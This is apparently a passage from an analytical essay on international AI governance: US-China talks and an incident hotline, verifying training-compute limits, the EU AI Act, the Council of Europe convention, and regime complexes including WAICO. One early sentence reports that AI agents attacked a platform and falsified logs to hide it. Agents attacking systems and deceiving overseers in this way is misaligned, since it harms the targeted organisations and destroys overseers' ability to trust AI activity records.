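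The announcement left out something that each of these steps needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

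Persuading the other side may be hardest. VOA reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company in that position might be unable to prove what had happened even if it handed over everything it had. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

Even so, the channel is the part of the relationship most likely to last. Neither government wants to go to war over a mistake, so both have reason to answer calls even when relations are bad. Stein calls this kind of cooperation coordination, and it needs little monitoring. Reporting one's own incidents needs more, because a government may prefer to hide an incident that embarrasses it or reveals what its models can do.

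The dialogue could eventually supply the missing rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators and lists three aims for November: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger voice for China and other countries in AI governance. Bessent said on 10 November that he aimed to exchange good practice in testing models before release, keep human judgement in command and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Both sets of aims are compatible with a reporting rule, but only the Chinese post calls for constraints on a side that fails to report, which would go well beyond a hotline.

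The two governments differ on which meeting was their first dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry says officials held it in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that the American administration regarded the November talks as the first. Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office.

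The next session, promised in September, was set for 27 November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government had publicly cancelled it over the new chip rule by then, which is a modest sign of durability, since holding a meeting requires little of them.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue within the same framework as the trade talks. Keohane would see an advantage in this, because governments that deal with each other on many issues have more to lose by cheating on one. But a quarrel over chips or rare minerals could interrupt the AI talks too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

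### What verification would add

In the prisoner's dilemma calculation, raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two lowered the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.91 to 0.67. Better verification could therefore sustain an agreement between governments that give much less weight to the future.

Breaches of the promises about human control are among the hardest to detect, because an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it looks much the same from outside as one who thinks carefully. If the chance of detecting a breach were one in a hundred, a government would have to value the next round at 99 percent of the present one to have reason to keep its promise. Few governments that face elections or rivals at home are that patient.

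The incident channel does not improve these odds, because a government that cheats deliberately will not report itself. It could help with false alarms, which the calculation left out. If one side wrongly believes the other has attacked it, an explanation it can check may keep cooperation going.

### Could anyone check a limit on training?

Researchers have proposed limiting how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed draft from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between a lower threshold and that limit would be monitored, and runs below the lower threshold would need no approval.

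*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments could check compliance with such limits because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. Participating countries would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. They would pressure countries outside the agreement with measures such as sanctions and visa bans.

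Proposals differ greatly on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷, which is a thousand times the lowest figure.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for detection. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000 chips more than nine months. A site of that size uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so foreign governments could probably find it from satellite images and power records. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would need to go inside or rely on monitoring devices in the chips.

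The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the American limit on remote access can be compared with these proposals. A Chinese company renting slightly fewer than 760 H200s would stay below the data-centre threshold and still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The US government currently tolerates more remote computing than the strictest of these proposals would let anyone use for one model.

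Inspectors would also start with an incomplete inventory. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, American export officers have lost track of many chips, or Chinese companies have rented them abroad. An agreement that included China could give inspectors the access to Chinese data centres that American officials now lack. But China would have to reveal chips it had obtained in breach of American law, and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into its own leading laboratories.

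Counting chips becomes less useful as researchers learn to train better models with less computation. The 2025 draft would therefore also restrict some research on AI methods, and it proposes checking compliance through interviews and whistleblower protection. Detecting banned research is much harder than finding a data centre, since a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to detect it, and warns that governments could misuse these methods and that published work could help evaders.

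Verification would also directly address only one of Jervis's conditions, the belief that the other side is willing to cooperate. Inspectors could show each government that the other was keeping to a limit, but both governments would first have to want a limit. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Rules on reporting incidents would be a more realistic first step, because neither government would have to give up its lead to accept them.

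## Binding law in Europe: the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

European law already contains the reporting rules that Washington and Beijing have yet to write. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful models must tell a regulator about serious incidents, and the regulator can fine them if they don't. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its convention on AI will also be binding law once enough governments ratify it, but no regulator will enforce it. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) analyses the two texts together because negotiators finalised them almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024.

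### Duties for model developers

The AI Act imposes four basic duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give businesses that build on its model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training material. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

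The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 29 days to do this at the speed assumed earlier. The EU allows training above this threshold but attaches further duties, whereas the strictest proposed treaty would ban training at a tenth of that level. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

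Training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer can calculate it before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply, but better training methods may produce an equally dangerous model with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

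### From a request to a fine

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose an American company offers a model above the threshold in France, and an agent built on it breaks into a hospital's network. The company must report the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the report is late or incomplete, the Office can demand documents and test the model. The Commission can order the company to add safeguards and, as a last resort, to withdraw the model from the EU market. If the Commission fines the company, the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice,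 which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million. In the model of repeated cheating, an impatient government broke its promise because the only penalty was losing later cooperation. A fine deters impatient companies too, and it does not depend on how their rivals respond. If the Commission caught one breach in ten and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine for a breach would be €90 million, and this company would comply whenever compliance cost less.

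The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission has more of an enforcement record under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under that law, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026 the AI Act also bans systems that generate such material.

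Legislators added that ban in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The package also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In Krasner's terms, this is a change within the regime, since the duties remain and only the dates have moved. It also shows that legislators can relax rules even when a strong enforcer holds companies to them.

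Within the European Union, AI has a governing body. Keohane's remark about the lack of binding authority does not apply there, although Krasner's definition still could. Member governments can rely on the Commission and the courts to hold developers to the rules, so they need not monitor each other closely.

### Who accepted the code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and includes a commitment to adopt a safety framework like those that companies promised in Seoul. Developers that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while those that don't must find another way to satisfy the AI Office.

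By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the Commission's list of signatories.

The Act binds Meta even though the company refused to sign the code, so the refusal means less than it seems to. Meta rejected one method of showing compliance, and xAI accepted part of it. A signature is equally hard to interpret, since a company may sign because it shares the code's aims or because its lawyers want a predictable relationship with the regulator.

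Mistral's case is more informative. The company, which is French, made the Seoul commitments in 2024 but was among the signatories that had published no safety framework by late 2025. It has now signed a code that requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, and the law behind the code provides for fines. If Mistral produces a framework for the Commission after failing to produce one under the Seoul commitments, legal force will be the most likely explanation.

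### Does the Brussels effect reach AI?

The Commission has authority over companies outside the Union only if they want to sell in it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) cites a classification of AI governance that lists "extraterritorial domestic regulations" separately from international agreements. The Act belongs in the first category because no foreign government agreed to it.

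The AI Act's rules may still spread beyond the EU. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" to describe how the EU sets standards for the rest of the world without other countries' agreement. She argues that the European market is so big that few large companies can afford to leave it. If the EU has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and the people it protects cannot easily move elsewhere, companies must comply for their European customers. Many then find it cheaper to make one product for all their markets than a separate version for Europe. Having paid for compliance, they may also press their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. Bradford calls the change in companies' conduct the de facto effect and the change in foreign law the de jure effect.

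For AI, the effect depends largely on whether a company can separate its European product from the rest. Training the most capable models is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train one for Europe and another for Brazil. If European law makes it change its copyright policy or improve its defences against theft, customers elsewhere will probably get the same model with the same protection. A developer can much more easily treat Europe differently when it releases a model. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its new Llama models that could process images. Notices that tell users they are talking to a machine are also easy to show only to Europeans. The effect should therefore be strong for duties that a developer fulfils during training and weak for those it fulfils at or after release.

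Even where companies behave the same way everywhere, the Act may not be the cause. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the code of practice existed, and California now has its own law on them, so a framework that covers American users does not show that the Act had any influence. The public summary of training material would be a better test, because leading developers had mostly not published this information before. If they also publish summaries for models they do not offer in Europe, that will be hard to explain without the Act.

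The evidence from governments outside Europe is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, copies much of the European law's structure, including extra duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computation. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, so it has little of the European law's deterrent effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop developers and users of AI from discriminating, and by late 2025 a task force was working on changes to it.

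Neither the United States nor Canada followed the EU's example. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no American federal law for systems such as language models, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament ended its session, which is weaker evidence against the EU's influence because Parliament did not reject the bill on its merits. The EU's own postponement also makes its law a less attractive model, since other governments can reasonably wait to see which rules survive.

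Even a complete Brussels effect would not amount to a regime. A company that follows European rules worldwide because making two versions would cost more does not expect its rivals to do the same, and would drop the rules if separate versions became cheap. Such companies would behave alike without accepting a common standard, as Waltz's states do when they balance against the strongest power. The de jure effect could come closer to a regime, but only if governments began to appeal to the shared rules when dealing with each other.

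### What the convention covers

When the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. The negotiations only partly support her claim.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention, opened for signature in Vilnius, obliges governments to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, equality, privacy and accountability, so a government whose existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. Each government must also assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain and have at least one independent body to oversee compliance. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention does not create any new human rights.

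The Council of Europe convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt. Governments must "address" the risks from private companies, but can choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations to them or take other measures.

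For example, suppose Switzerland has ratified the convention and software leads a Swiss city to refuse someone housing benefit. That person should be able to learn enough about the system to contest the decision. If a Swiss bank uses similar software to refuse a loan, whether the applicant has the same protection depends on what Switzerland has declared about private companies. If the intelligence service uses it to protect national security, the convention imposes no specific requirements, though other human rights law still applies.

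In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) used interviews to reconstruct how these gaps arose. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. American negotiators, who had no federal law to build on, insisted that governments should instead opt in to covering companies, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. The Americans did, however, want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that disregard human rights could not join while committing to little. The EU's members had just excluded national security from the AI Act and would not accept it in a treaty.

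Each of the two strongest parties thus secured the exemption it most needed. Companies' attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after a draft appeared in July 2023, which suggests they had noticed how little the treaty would require of them. The Commission got several ideas from the AI Act into the text, including duties proportionate to risk and notices for people who are dealing with a machine. But to secure wide participation, it gave up a default rule for the private sector, where the Act mostly applies, so the treaty shows at most a weak Brussels effect.

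### One ratification

By October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, had signed the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China, India and Russia have not signed it and took no part in the negotiations.

The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts as one signatory but not as a member state, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. Even with the EU's ratification, three more must therefore come from member states such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom, and a fourth from any other signatory. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting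 period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The EU ratified the convention easily. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Norway has also promised to apply them to companies. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" instead, so the treaty may protect a bank's customers differently in the two countries.

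The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments improve their reputation by signing a binding treaty and give up little until they ratify it, though the law of treaties forbids them to defeat its object and purpose in the meantime. But many may hesitate to join a body that could gradually narrow their choices while competitors stay outside.

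Slow parliaments could explain some of the delay. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took from November 2001 to March 2004 to get them. Governments outside Europe later joined it. In October 2026 the AI convention had been open for signature for slightly less time, though one ratification in two years is a slow start. Hoxtell expected the AI convention to enter into force eventually, but thought American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

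Which states ratify also matters. Of the 15 Council of Europe states on the list, seven are candidates for EU membership, which must adopt EU law before they can join. Three others, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, already adopt much of it to trade in the single market. These ten could bring the convention into force without showing that it had changed any state's plans. Ratification by Japan or the United Kingdom would be much stronger evidence of convergence.

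### A conference that can only recommend

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The conference can interpret the text, propose amendments, exchange information and help settle disputes. Each government must report to the conference within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that.

The conference cannot give a government orders, fine it or hear a complaint from a citizen. Its interpretations are not legally binding, although the Council of Europe says governments should take them into account "in good faith". Amendments need every party's acceptance, and any party can leave at a few months' notice. National courts and oversight bodies may enforce the obligations at home, but no international body can compel them to do so.

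The convention is therefore a clear example of law that depends on expectations. Suppose a government's report omits a system that its police use to predict crime. The other parties can ask why, publish a recommendation and remember the evasion the next time that government wants their help. If nobody asks, the duty to report will become a formality within a few years. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention does not cover companies and public bodies equally, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would improve this. The parties have not yet decided what a report must contain, so those that ratify first will largely determine how much the reports disclose for others to criticise.

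### Does legal force bring convergence?

Legal form and convergence can come apart, as four arrangements from inside and outside AI suggest.

| | Expectations largely converge | Expectations converge weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | The AI Act among EU members | The nuclear powers' treaty duty to negotiate disarmament |
| Not legally binding | Missile export controls among the partners, before the drone dispute | The AI summit declarations |

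The examples in the bottom row are firmer than those in the top row. The missile partners and the summit governments had no legal obligations, but the partners kept a common list for decades, while the summit governments let their plan for thresholds lapse. In the top row, the AI Act's place is provisional because member governments have not yet seen the Commission act against a major developer. The other entry comes from nuclear weapons because there is not yet a good example from AI. The convention does not belong there yet because it has not entered into force, and so far it shows only that governments are slow to bind themselves.

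Legal form and convergence can still affect each other. Convergence helped to produce the AI Act, which the EU could pass because its members already shared courts, a market and many expectations about regulation. The law may in turn produce more convergence, for example if it leads Mistral to write the framework it promised under the Seoul commitments. Four hand-picked cases cannot separate these influences. They support only the conclusion that a binding text does not guarantee convergence and that governments can sometimes converge without one.

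## Many overlapping institutions and no centre

A company that sells a large AI model worldwide may have to follow the AI Act in Europe and a law on safety frameworks in California, while also keeping the promises it made in Seoul and filling in the OECD's reporting form. No institution decides which of these comes first when they differ. Political scientists call such a set of institutions a regime complex, and the term has become the usual description of AI governance.

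### From one regime to many institutions

Krasner defined a regime for a single area of international relations, and his main example had one central agreement, GATT. Kal Raustiala and David Victor's 2004 paper *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* describes an area without a central agreement. The paper is about who controls the genes in seeds and wild plants, which breeders use to develop new crops. Until the 1980s most governments treated this material as a common heritage that anyone could collect. Biotechnology then made it more valuable, and negotiators in several forums wrote rules for it.

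Plant genetic material falls under at least three international agreements, none of which ranks above the others. Suppose a seed company collects a wild tomato in Peru, breeds a disease-resistant variety from it and patents the result. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, Peru has sovereign rights over the plant and can demand a share of the benefits. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property obliges members to protect new plant varieties, but it does not make the breeder prove that Peru consented. A third treaty, negotiated at the UN's food and agriculture agency in 2001, puts many food crops into a shared pool with standard terms of use.

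Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue area. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) points out that scholars later disagreed about whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term mainly because anyone who studied a single agreement would misunderstand it, since its negotiators were responding to the others. The 2001 treaty, for instance, commits its parties to pursue its aims "in harmony with" the biodiversity convention.

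Keohane and Victor applied the idea of a regime complex to climate policy in 2011. They placed institutions on a scale from a single body with comprehensive rules to scattered bodies with no identifiable core and few links between them, with regime complexes in between. They argued that governments had ended up with a complex on climate because their interests diverged and none could be sure what its own promises would cost or whether others would keep theirs. They thought a loose arrangement might adapt better than one big treaty, but they proposed criteria, such as coherence and accountability, for judging whether a complex worked well.

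### What governments can do with several institutions

With several institutions available, a government can work through the one whose members and rules suit it best. The United States stayed in the ten-member network that works on AI testing methods while its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance. China prefers the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority. Smaller powers can do this too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay, hedge, align selectively and act as go-betweens for rival camps. South Korea's AI law, which follows the European one in structure but carries only tiny fines, looks like an example of selective alignment.

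A government that dislikes a rule can also take the issue to another institution. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer showed how developing countries that had lost the argument over intellectual property at the World Trade Organization took it up again in bodies that deal with biodiversity, farming, health and human rights. Creating a new rule that conflicts with an old one can put pressure on everyone to renegotiate, even if the old rule is not repealed. Raustiala and Victor called this tactic "strategic inconsistency".

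Inconsistency can also arise by accident. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced the gases that damage it with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so success under the ozone treaty made climate change, the subject of a different treaty, worse. In 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too. The episode also illustrates the main advantage of having several institutions. The ozone treaty already had a fund and working procedures, so its members could deal with one group of greenhouse gases while climate negotiators were still arguing about the others.

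Most AI rules conflict less sharply than the rules in the Peruvian tomato dispute. The extra duties in the AI Act start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while California's law on safety frameworks starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under only the first, and its developer can satisfy both by following the stricter one. The claims of Peru and the seed company are harder to satisfy together. Because AI companies can comply with overlapping rules at some expense, governments are under less pressure to reconcile them.

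### Counting AI institutions

Counts of AI governance institutions vary. Global Partners Digital (2023), an organisation that works on technology and human rights, found more than 50 active international initiatives. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions in a 2025 study, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The field had grown by then, but the totals also depend on whether researchers count a single declaration as an institution.

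Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper, describes a dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. It treats a regime complex as having four dimensions, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how far they overlap (density) and whether any of them outranks the rest (hierarchy). In a later survey, *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) mapped AI along such dimensions and compared it with other cross-border issues. He wrote only that the institutions "resemble" a regime complex.

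Guey and colleagues summarise the 2025 study as finding no hierarchy, institutions concentrated in Europe and only weak differentiation by function. The weak differentiation should worry supporters of the current arrangement most, because a complex can be efficient if one body tests models, another writes standards and a third helps poorer countries, but in AI many bodies do similar things.

The concentration in Europe is part of a wider imbalance. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred had joined none. He was the principal researcher for the UN body that produced the estimate, and the UN had an interest in showing that narrower groups left most countries out. Including the universal UNESCO recommendation would also have changed the result. Still,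 a government that had no part in writing a rule has little reason to follow it or to expect the governments that wrote it to do so.

These counts measure how crowded the field is, but not whether its institutions affect one another. The draft report *Decoding AI Governance* tries to trace these links. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. The draft calls a text that others build on an "anchor" and the connections to it "hooks". The G7's reporting framework, for example, is an anchor for texts on managing risk and has a hook to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The draft also sorts AI policies by how abstract they are, from broad principles down to technical tools, and finds that the number of distinct layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that well-connected instruments can form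 a coherent system without becoming identical.

Policy makers and experts discussed the draft in April 2026. They regarded the OECD's principles and definition of an AI system as the closest thing to a universal anchor, which fits Schmitt's earlier description of a field that gravitates around the OECD. But they warned against "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundational that none of them organises anything. Some also said that reconciling overlapping requirements was hardest for small organisations and public bodies. A large developer can employ people to compare its duties under several frameworks, while a hospital buying its first diagnostic system probably can't.

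### One central body or many?

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Natorski notes that other proposals used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the European physics laboratory CERN as a model.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) had already drawn lessons from the history of other regimes. A central body has more political weight than several small ones, and governments save effort by sending delegates to one place. It can also stop governments from seeking out the weakest rules. But a large organisation may be slow to change, which is a serious fault when the technology moves fast, and it must choose between strict rules that few countries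 accept and weak ones that many do. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed central institution could help with a coherent set of issues, but that being locked into a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to organise themselves.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick started from the jobs that need doing and predicted "something less elegant" than a single organisation, with several institutions working within and across different functions. Considering each job separately makes the dispute more manageable, because the best structure may differ from one to the next. Having three ways to run the same test helps nobody, as the government institutes found in their first joint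 exercise. But several approaches to regulation may be useful while nobody knows which works, provided that someone compares the results.

Governments could also try to strengthen the institutions they have. This is difficult because states compete over AI and do not trust each other to show restraint, and the international bodies where they might settle this are often deadlocked or short of money. A new central organisation would have the same members and inherit both problems. Some proposals would build on existing bodies, which already have staff and procedures. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews such proposals, including one for a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance and others to extend the work of the agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications.

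Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further in favour of dispersal. It compares AI governance to the internet, a network of networks that keeps working if one part fails. But computers on the internet can pass messages along because they all follow the same protocols, whereas AI institutions often lack common definitions and tests. If one institution fails, as the summits did on thresholds, another does not automatically take over its work.

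Chesterman's essay reviews a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 study. The book treats AI governance as a changing regime complex. Chesterman finds that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining why those with power would do it, an objection that applies to almost every design. Companies decide which frontier models to build and when to release them, while states control markets, chips and the companies' legal freedom to act. Ambitious international institutions have usually followed a crisis, he argues, as the United Nations followed the Second World War, and governments had little desire or money for one when they discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024. For now the choice between a central body and many small ones is largely hypothetical, at least for binding rules.

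### China's organisation and the United Nations

China nevertheless founded a new organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

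Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from SESEC, a European project on standards in China. Most of the 37 were in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Fudan University (2026) names seven countries that signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Some or all of them may be among the eight.

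The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss that evidence and compare policies.

| | WAICO | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
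|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 founding states and at least eight more | 40 experts | Open to all UN members, with companies and civil society taking part |
| Mandate | Cooperation on AI, wider access to it, and its governance | Yearly report on the evidence, outside military uses | Discussion of AI governance, outside military uses |
| Decisions | Leadership and governance not yet settled when SESEC described it | Experts agree on findings, which bind nobody | No binding decisions; the chairs summarise the discussion |
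| Status in late 2026 | Agreement signed, headquarters to be in Shanghai | At work since the General Assembly appointed its members in February | First met in July; New York meeting due in 2027 |

The United States objected to the UN panel but could not block it, because each country has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto. The panel's work resembles that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The main difference is that one government commissioned the report, while nearly every government has a formal say in the panel. Rondeaux (2026), in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, took the panel's arrival as a sign that governments were still early in the discussion. The word "referee" overstates the panel's role, because it only reports on evidence and can't penalise anyone.

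WAICO could become more powerful, since its founders set it up as an independent organisation with states as members. Its voting rules will matter a great deal, because smaller countries could outvote China if every member has one vote, while China will probably dominate if votes depend on contributions. Guey and colleagues examined the plan a month before the signing and gave it one out of five for how developed its institutions were. They gave the UN bodies three and the EU's AI Act five.

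Guey and colleagues also compared the values of 15 institutions and texts. They scored how strongly each emphasises several values, from 0 to 1, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The AI Act scored −2, with full marks on rights and safety and zero on the other three. WAICO scored +2, and the UN bodies scored 0 because they combine development with human rights. Only a Chinese policy statement of 2023 shared WAICO's combination of a high score and membership open to any state. They concluded that WAICO filled a gap in the field and might anchor a second pole of AI governance.

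The finding is plausible, but the method makes it look firmer than it is. Openness counts towards the values score, and openness to all states is also the other axis of the comparison, so the two measures probably overlap. Nobody tested whether other researchers would assign the same scores. The coding of WAICO relied on Chinese statements of intent, which are usually broader than a negotiated law.

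The paper makes testable predictions, including that most members would be developing countries and that few would belong to the Global Partnership on AI. The first has held so far, and none of the 13 members that Xinhua and Fudan University name belonged to the Global Partnership before it merged with the OECD's work. But members may have joined simply because China is a large investor or neighbour, which would produce the same pattern without any shared view of AI governance.

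WAICO's relationship with the United Nations is still unclear. Its agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states. The UN also wants to close the gap between rich and poor countries. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and had good reason to print that remark, but Guterres probably would not have attended if he had seen WAICO purely as a rival.

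Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western groups, a complement to the UN, and a caucus in which developing countries agree on a position before they go to larger meetings. They think the caucus role fits best. It would also require the least of China, because a caucus needs no strict rules. But a ministry with two or three officials working on AI cannot attend every meeting, and if it sends them to Shanghai, it may have nobody left to read the UN panel's report.

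### A complex or a collection?

Strange found "regime" too vague, and "regime complex" could be even vaguer. A sceptic might suspect that scholars found no AI regime and used the grander term to describe its absence.

The suspicion is partly justified. Raustiala and Victor's complex consisted mainly of treaties with definite duties, whereas much of the supposed AI complex consists of declarations and voluntary codes. Adding more texts does not bring a field closer to being a regime if expectations do not converge on them. A field could score highly on Geith's dimensions of scale and density even if governments ignored every text in it.

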